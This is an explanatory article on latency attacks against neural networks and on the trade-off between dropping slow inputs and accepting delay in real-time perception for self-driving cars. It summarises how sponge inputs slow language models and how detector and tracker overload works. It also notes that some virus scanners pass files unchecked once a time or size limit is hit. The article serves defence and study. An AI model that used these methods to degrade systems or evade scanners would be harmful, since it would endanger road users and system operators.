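# Dropping slow inputs or accepting delay: latency defences for real-time AI and autonomous driving

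## How an input can slow a neural network, and what a deadline is

Latency is the time from when a system captures an input to when it has the result. Some inputs make an AI system compute for far longer than usual, either by accident or because someone designed them to. In a latency attack, someone feeds a system such inputs to try to make it slow rather than wrong. Engineers have four main ways to handle slow inputs: drop the input, accept the delay, process less data, or limit the work that any one input can cause.

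Whether to drop a slow input or wait for it depends on the setting. In bulk processing, a program works through many stored items, none of them urgent, and can drop a few slow ones with little loss. A self-driving car that drops a camera image may lose sight of the road, but if it waits for the result, it may brake too late. Comparing the two options requires knowing which parts of the computation take the most time and how useful a late result still is.

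### One camera frame, from the lens to the brakes

A frame is one camera image or laser scan. Frames arrive at regular intervals, which for a camera running at 30 frames per second means one every 33 milliseconds (ms). *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) describes a typical camera-based design, in which each image passes through sensing and perception to the modules that plan the path and control the vehicle.

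Software first resizes the image and converts its colours. A neural network called the object detector then outputs boxes around possible cars, pedestrians and signs, with a confidence score for each box. Because the detector usually produces several boxes for the same object, non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. A tracker matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames and keeps a list of the tracked objects. The planner uses this list, the lanes and the free road to choose a path, then sends brake, throttle and steering commands to the vehicle's electronic controls.

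| Step | What its computing time depends on |
|---|---|
| Resizing and colour conversion | Image size, which is constant for a given camera |
| Detector network | The network and the image size; nearly constant in many designs |
| NMS | The number of candidate boxes, roughly squared |
| Tracker | Boxes in the frame multiplied by objects on the list |
| Planning | The route and the surroundings |
| Brake command | Nothing in the image |

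The detector network performs the same multiplications on an empty road as on a full one if the image size stays the same. Largely for this reason, *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave preprocessing and the main body of the network low priority in its timing analysis. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) supports that choice with newer measurements of three recent detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded Nvidia computer. The detectors took between 0.99 and 1.01 times as long on frames altered to produce many false detections as on ordinary frames.

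By contrast, older two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN have more work to do on a busy street, because they first propose regions of the image and then examine them. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of objects Faster R-CNN detected and its post-processing time, which is the time spent on work after the network's main pass. For YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, the correlation was 0.43. Some newer networks are also designed to vary how much work they do, for instance by stopping early on easy images. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists this design among the main sources of variable computation.

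Planning takes less time than perception, but the time varies widely. Liu and colleagues timed eleven programs, including a route planner that averaged 79 ms, with a gap of 97 ms between its fastest and slowest runs, and a local path planner that averaged 23 ms, with a gap of 73 ms. A lane detector had the widest gap of the eleven, 282 ms, though it averaged only 82 ms. Lane detectors of this kind mark pixels that may belong to a lane and then group them, and the grouping takes longer when there are more pixels.

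### Why NMS slows as boxes multiply

NMS discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest by score, computes how much each pair of boxes overlaps, and deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. Filtering takes time proportional to the number of boxes, and sorting takes only slightly more. The overlap computation takes the most time because it compares every pair of boxes. Increasing the number of boxes 200-fold, from 100 to 20,000, increases the number of pairs about 40,000-fold, from 4,950 to about 200 million.

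Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, worked out how this growth appears on a clock. With *n* candidate boxes, the time is roughly

- a constant, *T*<sub>base</sub>, while *n* stays below some threshold *N*;
- *αn*² once *n* exceeds it,

where *N*, *α* and *T*<sub>base</sub> depend largely on the hardware. Below the threshold, the fixed overhead of starting the computation hides the cost of the comparisons. A finer version of the formula, *s*(*n*² + *bn*), adds the number *b* of boxes that survive. As *b* cannot exceed *n*, the survivors can at most double the time, and the number of boxes entering NMS matters far more than the number leaving it.

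Their measurements on a Jetson NX, a small embedded board, show that the time barely changed at low candidate counts but rose sharply at high ones. Detection and NMS together took 16.6 ms for an ordinary photograph with 3 candidate boxes and 16.7 ms for one with 234. An altered image with 4,098 candidates took 18.7 ms. At 24,000 candidates, close to this detector's maximum of 25,200, the time reached 218 ms. Ordinary photographs produced far fewer candidates, which helps to explain why developers who tested on clean images and fast processors had paid little attention to how long NMS takes.

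How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. In common implementations, NMS time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, but filters, confidence thresholds and parallel hardware all change the measured time. In their survey, Gu and colleagues discuss an independent evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, who concluded that no reachable number of boxes would push NMS past a budget of 100 to 500 ms on a graphics processor (GPU). On an ordinary processor, NMS could take two seconds with YOLOv5, which passes it up to 25,000 boxes, but stayed under half a second with YOLOv8, which passes at most 8,000. The GPU conclusion came from timing NMS on synthetic boxes and comparing the curves with the budgets, not from running each attack on each device. It is also hard to reconcile with the 218 ms that Chen and colleagues recorded, and even a 100 ms budget is three frame intervals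 long. A slowdown figure for NMS is best read as applying only to the detector, configuration and hardware tested.

Several recent detectors do not use NMS. They are trained to output one box per object, and they evaluate a fixed number of slots for every image (300 in RT-DETR and 8,400 in the YOLO versions that Gu and colleagues tested for *TrackFlood*). This removes the quadratic step from detection, but the boxes still go to the tracker.

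### How a tracker carries work from one frame to the next

Most driving systems that track objects repeat the same cycle for each frame. The tracker predicts where every object on its list should now be, usually by assuming steady motion. It then scores every pairing of a listed object with a new box and looks for the best overall match. Finally, it updates the positions of matched objects, treats unmatched boxes as candidates for new entries, and removes objects that have gone unmatched for too long.

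With *m* objects on the list and *n* boxes in the frame, scoring the pairs takes work proportional to *m* × *n*. Finding the best match can take longer, because in the worst case the work grows with the cube of the larger of *m* and *n*.

A tracker keeps an object on its list for a set number of frames, *R*, after it disappears, because a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van will probably reappear. Ma and colleagues calculated that if the detector can deliver at most *D* boxes per frame, and each frame's boxes match nothing already on the list, the list can grow to *R* × *D* entries and matching a single frame can take *R* × *D*² comparisons. The default *R* in the *TrackFlood* tests is 30 frames, or about one second of video. With that setting and a hypothetical limit of 100 boxes, the list can reach 3,000 objects and each frame can require 300,000 comparisons. A quiet street with 20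 listed objects and 10 boxes requires 200 comparisons per frame.

Unlike NMS, which starts afresh with each image, the tracker keeps objects from earlier frames. After a burst of false boxes, it has to match even a simple frame against the long list that the burst left behind. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports a test on the Jetson AGX Orin in which an attack built to exploit this memory raised the average length of the list from about 20 objects to 1,678. Tracking time rose from 3.3 ms to 140 ms, more than four frame intervals.

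Trackers also differ in how they use their time. ByteTrack and OC-SORT spend most of it on matching. DeepOCSORT also runs a small network on every box to compare appearances, so each box takes longer to process. BoT-SORT can compensate for camera movement by analysing the whole image, which adds a large but predictable amount of time, regardless of the number of boxes. In tests by Gu and colleagues, BoT-SORT with this compensation missed some of its 33 ms deadlines even under the weakest alterations they tried, because the fixed part alone used so much of the available time.

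### Sponge examples

Research on inputs that make a neural network use more time or energy began mainly with text. An input crafted to do this is called a sponge example. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2020) introduced the idea and presented it as the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning parts of a system.

Their attacker cannot touch the machine but can send it inputs with no limit on how often. They considered three levels of knowledge. One attacker knows the network's structure and parameters. Another knows neither but can query the system freely and measure the time or energy each reply takes. The third can neither query the system nor take measurements, and has to reuse inputs that worked on another system. To find sponges, the researchers mostly used a genetic algorithm. They generated random inputs, kept the tenth that took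 the most time or energy, recombined and altered these, and repeated the process.

Language models proved vulnerable because their computation depends on how many tokens, or fragments of words, the input breaks into and how many the model generates. The word "Athazagoraphobia" breaks into 4 tokens. With one typing error it breaks into 7, and a string of the same length made of letters and slashes breaks into 16. A translation model also keeps generating text until it produces an end marker, so an input that delays the marker makes the computation longer. Across the language tasks, sponges often increased time and energy use about 30-fold.

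In the best-known result, Shumailov and colleagues raised the latency of Microsoft's commercial Azure translator from 1 ms to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, with inputs of only 50 characters. They were guided by response times alone. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. Four separate runs gave similar results, and they reported the weakness to Microsoft.

An attacker cannot enlarge an image classifier's computation, because software resizes images to a standard size before classification. However, some specialised chips exploit sparsity, saving energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a crafted image can leave fewer zeros to skip. On a simulated chip of this kind, sponge images raised the energy use of image classifiers by 1 to 3%. The effect was too small to observe reliably on GPUs. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, later researchers also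 found increases of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original vision results.

The paper nevertheless warned that a sponge example might slow a self-driving car's vision system enough to crash it. This was an inference, because the researchers had tested language models and image classifiers. A classifier labels the whole picture, so it has no boxes to compare and no list of objects to maintain. Chen and colleagues later found a large delay in NMS, and Ma and colleagues found a larger one in tracking. These findings supported the concern about cars, though the original experiments included neither step. As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a cutoff, which stops work on an input once it has used a set amount of time or energy.

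### Crowded scenes, shared processors and heat

A frame can be slow to process even without an attack. Liu and colleagues ran detectors on recordings of city streets, residential areas and open roads. Processing time varied widely between these settings for Faster R-CNN and the lane detector PINet, but stayed about the same for YOLOv3. Simulated rain made processing faster. At 200 mm of rain per hour, PINet's average time fell from 229 to 190 ms because the blurred image yielded fewer possible lanes to examine. Processing can therefore be fast when perception is poor, and a monitor that measures only processing time would miss the problem.

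Programs also compete for the same processor. When YOLOv3 ran alone on an embedded board, the standard deviation of its running times was about 2% of the mean. With a second network running beside it, the figure rose to 14 or 15% under the usual scheduling rules. The figure for PINet, already about a third, hardly changed. Some of these delays occur because a GPU task, once started, runs to its end even if a more urgent one is waiting. Delivering images also adds variation, which grows with the number of programs that receive the same camera feed.

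Heat can also slow a network, though its effect takes longer to build. Processors reduce their own speed when cooling cannot keep up, which engineers call thermal throttling. Shumailov and colleagues drove a GPU past its throttling temperature in several experiments and sometimes crashed its drivers. They also found that energy use and latency could differ by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations. Laboratory timings of driving software tend to leave out the throttling that could occur in a car parked in the sun. For example, both Liu and colleagues and *TrackFlood* fixed the clock speeds of their boards before measuring.

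### What a late result is worth

A deadline is the time by which a result must be ready to be of full use. Slack is the time left between the finish of a computation and its deadline:

slack = deadline − finish time

Negative slack means a missed deadline. Lateness, which the survey by Gu and colleagues calls tardiness, is how long after the deadline the result arrives. Suppose a frame arrives at time zero and its deadline is 33 ms later. A result at 25 ms leaves 8 ms of slack. A result at 60 ms has −27 ms of slack, so it is 27 ms late. From 33 ms until 60 ms, the computation is an overrun because it is still running after its deadline.

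The 33 ms deadline in this example is the time until the camera delivers its next frame. Other deadlines come from the car's movement. Liu and colleagues cite a requirement that a car travelling at 40 km/h in a city should update its perception and decisions roughly once per metre, which allows about 100 ms for each update. The right deadline for a given vehicle depends on its speed, its braking distance and the design of its control software.

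To guarantee that a task meets its deadline, an engineer needs its worst-case execution time, a proven upper bound on how long the computation can take. Developers often rely instead on the longest time seen in testing, although a later input may take longer. The slowest run of the lane detector LaneNet took about 340 ms, but more than 95% of its runs finished within 160 ms, so a schedule that reserves 340 ms for each run leaves the processor idle for more than half of that time on most frames. For NMS and tracking, a proven bound has to assume the largest possible number of boxes and tracked objects, so it may be far longer than the computation ever takes in ordinary traffic.

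A task can run past its deadline unless the system stops it. Liu and colleagues tried a scheduler that gives priority to the task with the nearest deadline but lets tasks continue after their deadlines have passed. YOLOv3's times varied more under this scheduler than under simpler scheduling rules. Liu and colleagues noted that stopping late tasks would have made the timing steadier, but the system would have processed fewer frames.

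Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the kind of deadline. A deadline is hard if any miss counts as a failure of the whole system, as in a pacemaker or a car's engine control. It is firm if a late result is worthless but an occasional miss is tolerable. On a production line, for example, the sorting arm can't remove a faulty part that has already passed it, but the line keeps running. A deadline is soft if a late result loses value gradually, as delayed video does in a call.

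A photograph in an archive has no urgent deadline, so the decision to stop processing it depends on how much computation it needs. It is harder to say whether a camera frame in a car has a firm or a soft deadline. If the deadline is firm, a late result is useless, so nothing is lost by abandoning the computation once the deadline has passed. If it is soft, a late result still has some use, which can vary between objects in the same image. A result that arrives 60 ms after capture still gives the correct position of a parked lorry, but a cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres per second has moved 30 centimetres by then.

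## The case for dropping slow inputs

The simplest response to a slow input is to stop processing it. Shumailov and colleagues proposed such a cutoff in the paper that introduced sponge examples, and Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) have since recommended one in *Securing AI Systems*, an official guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute. A cutoff is easy to build, but it has drawbacks because of the inputs it discards.

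### Setting a cutoff from ordinary inputs

Shumailov and colleagues propose that, before releasing a system, the developer measures how much time or energy each of a range of ordinary inputs takes and uses these measurements to choose a threshold. Once in use, the system stops any computation that reaches the threshold and returns an error message. This limits the time or energy that any single input can use, whoever made it, so the defender can contain an attack without recognising it.

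The method works best where ordinary and malicious inputs need very different amounts of computation. In one English-to-German translation model, short ordinary inputs used an average of 8.6 joules on a GPU, random strings 13.3 joules and malicious sponge examples 239 joules. A 20-joule threshold would stop the average sponge example before it used a tenth of that energy, while allowing the average ordinary input more than twice the energy it needs.

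On other tasks, sponges and ordinary inputs use amounts of energy too similar for a threshold to be useful. In a test where a model judges whether short English sentences are grammatical, sponges used only 11% more energy than ordinary inputs. For the image classifier ResNet-18, on a simulated chip, ordinary images used 51.7 millijoules on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the genetic algorithm's sponges used 51.8. No threshold can separate those two groups of images, and one would prevent little harm anyway, because the sponges use almost no extra energy.

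The developer also has to choose what to measure. Shumailov and colleagues found that running time was noisy because it depended on the state of the hardware, while energy use stayed fairly stable. Similar servers can differ widely, so a threshold copied from one machine to another may reject many legitimate inputs or never take effect. Shumailov and colleagues proposed the cutoff but did not test how many legitimate inputs it would reject.

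Many systems already limit computation in some way, though often loosely. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a maximum output length of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. Such a limit eventually stops a runaway computation, but an attacker can still force the model to produce output up to the maximum length.

### How the threshold sets the loss

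If the developer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the profile, the processing time that 99% of ordinary inputs stay below, the system will drop one ordinary input in a hundred. Whether that loss is small depends on how many inputs arrive and how fast.

| Threshold, as a percentile of ordinary inputs | Honest images lost from an archive of one million | Honest frames lost per hour from a camera at 30 frames per second |
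|---|---|---|
| 99th | 10,000 | 1,080 |
| 99.9th | 1,000 | 108 |
| 99.99th | 100 | about 11 |

These figures hold only if later inputs resemble the profiled ones. A high percentile also needs a large profile. Among 1,000 sample inputs, only about one lies above the 99.9th percentile, which is too few to set a threshold reliably. In the LaneNet timings by Liu and colleagues, a cutoff at 160 ms would more than halve the lane detector's longest run but discard up to one result in twenty.

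A higher cutoff drops fewer honest inputs but lets an attacker use more computation per input. Suppose a translation service normally spends 20 ms on a query, stops at 100 ms and accepts ten queries a second from each client. At that rate, an ordinary client occupies a fifth of one processor, while a client whose queries all run to the cutoff occupies all of it. Shumailov and colleagues pointed out that limiting the number of queries cannot protect a system by itself, because sponge inputs increase the computation per query without increasing the number of queries. A cutoff limits the time spent on each query but not the total, and Gu and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can stay just under every individual limit and still overload the system.

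A threshold that is too strict can do more damage than the attack it guards against. The survey by Gu and colleagues covers TrackShield, a defence that discards probable false objects from a tracker's list when the workload looks abnormal. On ordinary video with no attacker present, its cautious setting lowered a standard tracking score by 0.97 points, while its most aggressive setting lowered the score from 57.19 to 14.70.

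### A million images and a cutoff

Consider an illustrative archive of one million images, each of which takes 20 ms to process. The whole job takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. Now suppose that 1% of the images take 600 ms instead:

- without a cutoff, the job takes 990,000 × 0.02 + 10,000 × 0.6 = 25,800 seconds;
- with a cutoff at 100 ms, it takes 990,000 × 0.02 + 10,000 × 0.1 = 20,800 seconds.

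The cutoff saves 5,000 seconds, about a fifth of the total, and leaves 10,000 images without a result. The operator can run these again later without a limit, perhaps overnight when the machines are idle. Retrying all of them takes another 6,000 seconds and brings the total to 26,800. That is 1,000 seconds more than without a cutoff, because the first 100 ms spent on each slow image was wasted. With these numbers, the cutoff reduces total work only if fewer than five in six of the dropped images ever need a result. Even with a full retry, though, 99% of the results are ready after 20,800 seconds, and a few pathological files cannot delay everyone else's.

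Dropping is safe here because the images are independent, no urgent task depends on any single image, and the operator keeps the originals and a record of which ones failed. In practice, each of these conditions can be false.

Software often groups images into batches, which can make the result for one image depend on the others. Gu and colleagues note that Ultralytics, a widely used package for running YOLO detectors, abandons the remaining images in a batch once a time limit passes. One slow image near the start can therefore leave later images without results, even if they would have been quick to process. A retry list then has to include every skipped image as well as the one that caused the delay.

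The example also assumes that slow images are rare. If an attacker could make every image run to the 100 ms cutoff, the job would take 100,000 seconds and produce nothing. Gu and colleagues describe a less extreme case in AESOP, an attack on a pipeline of connected models. The pipeline was defended by batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds, but under attack either throughput collapsed or 96.7% of the data was lost. In another system in the survey, small devices send difficult inputs to a shared cloud service. During a flood of requests, capping the total number from unidentified senders cut the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms, but the service then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified senders, up from 2.8%.

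### When a filter runs out of time

Even in bulk work, an unfinished item cannot always wait harmlessly. A mail server that scans attachments for viruses must either deliver or hold a message whose scan has not finished. A filter that cannot complete its check fails open if it lets the item through and fails closed if it blocks it.

ClamAV, a free virus scanner, has a cutoff with the same purpose as the one for neural networks. According to its release notes, the developers added a limit on scan time, two minutes by default, to prevent denial of service from excessively long scans. The command-line scanner fails open at that limit. Its help text, as revised in *Adds missing clamscan --max-scantime documentation*, describes a file that takes longer to scan as "skipped and assumed clean". The revision also added the limit's unit, milliseconds, which the earlier text had omitted. An administrator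 who assumed the unit was seconds would have set the cutoff a thousand times too short, and the scanner would have passed large files as clean without finishing its check.

The same thing happens with size limits. According to openSUSE's *clamscan(1)* manual page, when a file exceeds the permitted size, the scanner stops at the limit and marks the file "OK". Administrators can ask for an alert instead, but the ClamAV 1.5.3 settings that Arch Linux publishes leave it off by default. The alert's description in those settings lists limits on file size, total data and nested archives, but not the time limit. When ClamAV scans a file as a program opens it, the default is also to allow access if the scan fails, because denying access could disrupt the computer in unexpected ways.

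Some products fail open even when an administrator has asked for strictness. NetApp storage systems can require a virus scan before they release a file, but they release files above the maximum scan size unscanned even if scanning is mandatory, according to NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan*. All of these documented defaults show how someone could get a file past a scanner by making it take more work to check, but not how often anyone does so.

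The mail server MDaemon fails closed when an attachment exceeds the ClamAV scanner's limits on size or nesting, and quarantines the message. Its help page, *Messages quarantined for ClamAV*, explains how administrators can raise the limits or turn off the alert, but cautions that limits set too high could let the scanner use up the machine's resources and slow the mail. The policy also delays large but harmless archives. Attackers can exploit failing closed too. Gu and colleagues discuss programs that verify a neural network's answers and withhold any they cannot verify. An attacker who can trigger the withholding at will can deny service without slowing anything down.

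For mail, failing closed is usually better, since an administrator can release a quarantined message but cannot recall a virus from a computer that has already run it. The error message that Shumailov and colleagues propose leaves the choice between failing open and failing closed to the program that receives it. In a car, a planner that treats a missing result as an empty list of obstacles fails open, and the software cannot pause traffic until a second check is complete.

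A cutoff may also take effect late. In January 2021, ClamAV developer Micah Snyder wrote on the project's mailing list that the scanner checks the clock only from time to time, so it can run past its limit while unpacking or parsing a file. He thought a separate watchdog process would be better, but ClamAV did not use one. An extra second rarely matters when the limit is two minutes. Neural networks on GPUs have a similar problem on a much shorter timescale, because a GPU task usually runs to its end once it has started, and an overshoot of 30 ms uses up a whole frame interval.

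### Why the losses fall on hard cases

A cutoff drops inputs that take too long to process. Processing time often depends on content, so the dropped images or sentences are not a random sample.

Unfamiliar text takes a language model the most time and energy to process. Shumailov and colleagues compared a model reading rare words to a person who corresponds with an academic from another field and has to look up every technical term. A cutoff on a translation archive would therefore tend to remove specialist documents and badly spelled messages before routine business letters. The same researchers found a smaller effect in images. Across the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, some categories consistently used more energy because they left fewer zeros for a chip to skip, and similar networks tended to agree on which. The differences are slight, so a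 generous threshold would not affect these categories, but one strict enough to catch image sponges would reject ordinary images from them first.

The pattern is stronger in object detection, at least in designs whose computation grows with the number of objects. Suppose a city uses such a detector to count pedestrians in a million street photographs, of which 990,000 show five people each and 10,000 show crowds of a hundred. A cutoff that removes only the crowded photographs loses 1% of the images and about 17% of the people. The city would underestimate foot traffic most in the places where it most needed the figure. A detector for use in cars, if trained on the remaining photographs, would have almost no examples of crowds to learn from.

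Retrying the dropped images corrects this bias, which is a reason to do it even when it takes more computation in total than having no cutoff. If retrying them all takes too much computation, the operator can process a random sample of the failures and estimate what the rest contain. Both remedies need time and a stored copy of the input. On the road, the hard cases are busy junctions and crowded crossings, and the car has already passed them by the time a retry finishes.

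### When a newer frame is waiting

Still, there is a good argument for dropping work in real-time systems. A camera frame describes a changing scene, and the next frame describes it better, so new work should take priority over old.

The relevant measure is the age of the newest result, which is the time since the capture of the latest frame whose result is available. Researchers who study networked sensors call a similar quantity the age of information. The age of the newest result differs from throughput, the number of frames processed per second, and improving one can worsen the other.

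Suppose that frames arrive every 33 ms and each takes 50 ms to process. If the system keeps every frame and works through them in order, it falls 17 ms further behind with each one. Counting from zero, the result for frame *k* is

age on completion = 50 + 17*k* ms

old when it becomes available. Frame 60, which the camera captured about two seconds into the drive, is more than a second old by then, and at 40 km/h the car has moved about 12 metres since its capture. The processor has never been idle and has not lost a frame, yet the planner is steering by a scene that is well out of date.

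If a queue of length one replaces the waiting line, it holds only the latest frame and overwrites it when another arrives. Each time the processor becomes free, it takes a frame at most 33 ms old and finishes it 50 ms later. The result is therefore at most 83 ms old when it arrives and at most 133 ms old when the next one replaces it. The system still produces 20 results per second, and it discards about one frame in three before spending any computation on it. For a planner that needs current positions, this is clearly better than processing every frame in order. However, objects move further between the frames the tracker receives, which makes them harder to match.

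A queue of length one discards frames that are still waiting, but it does nothing about a slow frame already being processed. That requires a cutoff, which could be as simple as abandoning the current frame when the next one arrives 33 ms later. If one frame would take 600 ms and the next only 20 ms, this rule gives the car a fresh result 53 ms after the slow frame's capture, instead of after more than half a second. But if every frame takes 50 ms, the rule abandons each one before it finishes and the car never gets a result, whereas waiting would have given it 20 a second. Freshness is therefore a good reason to skip old frames in the queue under almost any load, but a good reason to abandon work in progress only when the next frame is likely to be faster. Whether to abandon a frame thus depends on how slow frames cluster and how harmful a missing result is compared with a late one.

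### Battery drain and driving

Shumailov and colleagues similarly limited their proposal. They thought a cutoff would often be enough against an attacker who wants to drain a battery. The harm in that case is the total energy used, which can be capped by limiting both each input and the number of inputs the device accepts. A phone that refuses a few strange messages loses little and still has power for the rest of the day.

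They did not extend this to a car under an attack meant to jam its vision in real time. That attacker wants the car to have no usable result when it needs one, and a cutoff can do this as surely as a delay. Gu and colleagues note more generally that a timeout turns delay into missing, partial or refused results, so evaluations of timeouts should count those losses as well as the time saved. Kiribuchi and colleagues pair the cutoff with a fallback, such as switching to simpler processing under excessive load. For a car's vision, Shumailov and colleagues call for designing the system for its worst-case performance, with a fallback way of driving if necessary, such as slowing to a stop in the lane while alerting the driver.

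## The case for accepting delay

A late result can still be useful. Suppose a detector takes 200 ms to find a pedestrian at the kerb. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 28 centimetres in that time, but the planner still receives the information that someone is there and roughly where. A second detection will show which way the person is walking. If the system had abandoned the frame after 33 ms, the planner would have had none of this information.

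Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, argued that it is too strict to require every frame to finish before the next one arrives. In their view, a perception program may run for longer than a frame interval if the system can estimate the current scene at any moment. Designers of control software have a similar rule for overruns, which Xu, Ganguli and colleagues call Skip-Next in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. Under this rule, the late job runs to its end and the scheduler skips the next one. The opposite rule, Kill, stops a job at its deadline. Xu and colleagues add that a missed deadline may matter little in steady driving but a great deal in a sharp manoeuvre. They would therefore measure how far a miss pushes the vehicle off its intended path instead of counting every miss as a failure.

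Waiting helps only up to a point, which depends on the car's speed and braking distance. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may, in effect, not have perceived the pedestrian. Within that limit, engineers can install enough computing power to keep the wait short, correct the result for its lateness, or use a faster model to drive in the meantime.

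### Enough computing power for the slowest input

If the computer is fast enough for the slowest possible input, every frame finishes on time and none needs to be dropped. But it is hard to determine how long the slowest possible input takes to process.

On a simple processor, an analyst can bound a program's running time by adding up the longest path through it. Xu and colleagues explain that the caches, pipelines and layers of memory in modern processors make the running time of a single task vary widely, with rare but very long runs. This makes a tight upper bound on running time hard to prove. Graphics processors add to the problem, partly because their tasks run to the end once started. Another difficulty, which Liu, Dong and colleagues point out in *Prophet*, is that CUDA, the Nvidia software that runs programs on its GPUs, is not open source. An analyst who cannot inspect how the software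 orders competing tasks has little basis for proving how long any of them will wait.

Sharing a GPU can cause long waits even on ordinary roads. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran four perception programs on the same camera images, three of them on one GPU, and combined the four results for each image. Each program usually took less than 200 ms, but the gap between combined results was usually more than 250 ms and sometimes exceeded 800 ms. The gaps were longer because each combination had to wait for the slowest program and the programs often skipped different frames.

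Developers measure running times and add a margin, such as the 50% buffer on processor use that Xu and colleagues mention. An attacker can far exceed that margin by choosing inputs unlike the tested ones. On the Jetson NX, Chen and colleagues measured 17 ms for ordinary photographs, so a 50% margin would have allowed 25 ms, but their slowest altered image took 218 ms. Testing with known attacks gives a better estimate of the worst case but does not guarantee it, since Gu and colleagues caution that most attack studies find computationally demanding inputs by searching and do not establish a true maximum.

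A limit in the program is a better starting point. The detector in those tests has a maximum number of boxes, so a developer could measure how long it takes at that maximum and buy hardware fast enough to handle it. Cutting 218 ms to one frame interval would take a processor about six and a half times as fast, and most of that speed would be unused in ordinary traffic. It is cheaper to lower the limit, as networks with a fixed limit on work do.

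Adding processors also has a different effect from using a faster one. *Chanakya* (2021) compared a Faster R-CNN detector on one GPU with the same detector on a simulated machine with unlimited GPUs. The extra GPUs increased the number of frames processed per second, but each frame took as long as before.

### Predicting where objects are now

If some delay is unavoidable, the system can correct for it. The simplest correction assumes that an object keeps its velocity *v* during the delay Δ:

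predicted position = observed position + *v*Δ

A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second should be half a metre further along 100 ms after capture. This prediction is wrong if the cyclist brakes or turns. With a constant acceleration *a* and a delay Δ, the error is ½*a*Δ², so a delay ten times as long makes the error a hundred times as large. At 3 metres per second squared, the prediction is off by 1.5 centimetres after 100 ms and by 1.5 metres after a second.

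Li and colleagues turned this problem into a research field called streaming perception. Standard tests compare a detector's boxes with the true positions in the image it processed, however long the processing took. At every frame time *t*, their test takes the last result the system finished before *t* and compares it with the true positions at *t*. It scores the results with average precision (AP), a common measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 100. A slow detector therefore loses points whenever objects move while it is processing an image.

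They applied the test to 24 urban driving videos at 30 frames per second, using one desktop GPU.

| System | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, delay ignored | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, delay counted | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector that fits within a frame interval | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mid-sized detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same with better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
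| The same with scheduling and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same with larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The detector that met the 33 ms deadline scored half as high as one that missed it by 24 ms, because it had to use a much smaller image and overlooked most small objects. Once the system could forecast, an even slower setting scored best. This is good evidence for accepting moderate delay, but the benefit disappears quickly, as the 700 ms row shows. Simulating unlimited GPUs raised the best score only to 20.3, little more than half the score with delay ignored.

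The scheduling gain came from a counterintuitive rule that the processor should sometimes sit idle. Suppose frames arrive every 33 ms and each takes 60 ms to process. When the processor finishes the first frame, the latest one is already 27 ms old, so starting on it immediately would produce a result that is 87 ms old. If the processor instead waits 6 ms for a new frame, the result will be only 60 ms old.

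Li and colleagues made their forecasts with a Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position and velocity and corrects the estimate whenever a detection arrives. Later researchers trained the detector itself to output future positions. *StreamYOLO*, the detector in *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), finishes within one frame interval, so it only has to predict the next frame. Slower or less regular systems must choose how far ahead to predict. According to *4DSegStreamer* (2025), the methods DaDe, MTD and Transtreaming pick the forecast that best matches the actual delay. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended the test to three-dimensional perception with random delays.

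Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026), in *Bend the Clock*, applied forecasting to event cameras, which report changes in brightness as they happen instead of taking whole images. On driving data, a 33 ms delay lowered an existing detector's score from 47.4 to 43.2, and a Kalman filter raised it to 45.6. They trained their own detector, ChronoFuse, to predict objects' positions 33 ms after its input ended. It scored 46.2, recovering 71.8% of the loss, and added less than a millisecond of computing time.

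Sen and colleagues sorted the objects into three equal groups by how far they moved relative to their size. The slowest group lost 0.5 points because of the delay, and the fastest lost 10.1. ChronoFuse recovered 7.8 of those 10.1 points.

These results do not apply directly to latency attacks. ChronoFuse always predicts 33 ms ahead, and Sen and colleagues leave adapting to changing delays for future work. The detector they built it on already took more than 37 ms on a tenth of its runs. If an attack stretched processing to 200 ms, the predicted positions would be far out of date by the time they arrived. The older Kalman filter handles unexpected delays better because it runs just before each output, when the system knows how much time has passed. It needs less than 2 ms on an ordinary processor, at least with a normal number of objects to match.

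Methods of this kind cannot place an object the system has never seen. If a child steps out from behind a van while the detector is busy, the system has no earlier positions to project forward.

### A slow model beside a fast one

Some recent driving systems use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and writes a judgement about the scene. These models can reason about unusual situations, but they are slow because they generate text one token at a time. In *PRIMA* (2024), a VLM planner took about 4.7 seconds to make a decision that was due every 2 seconds, too slow for strict real-time use. A lighter version that outputs three labels without written reasoning took about 150 ms, or roughly 400 ms including planning. *FlashDrive* (2026) made a single large driving model 4.7 times as fast, but the model still took 151 ms, which is more than four camera frames.

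Many designers therefore accept that the large model is slow and run a fast one beside it. *DriveVLM* (2024) describes an early version of this design in a real car. The vision-language model averaged 410 ms on one chip while a conventional driving system ran at a high rate on another. Because the chips are separate, a slow answer from the vision-language model takes no processor time from the system that is steering.

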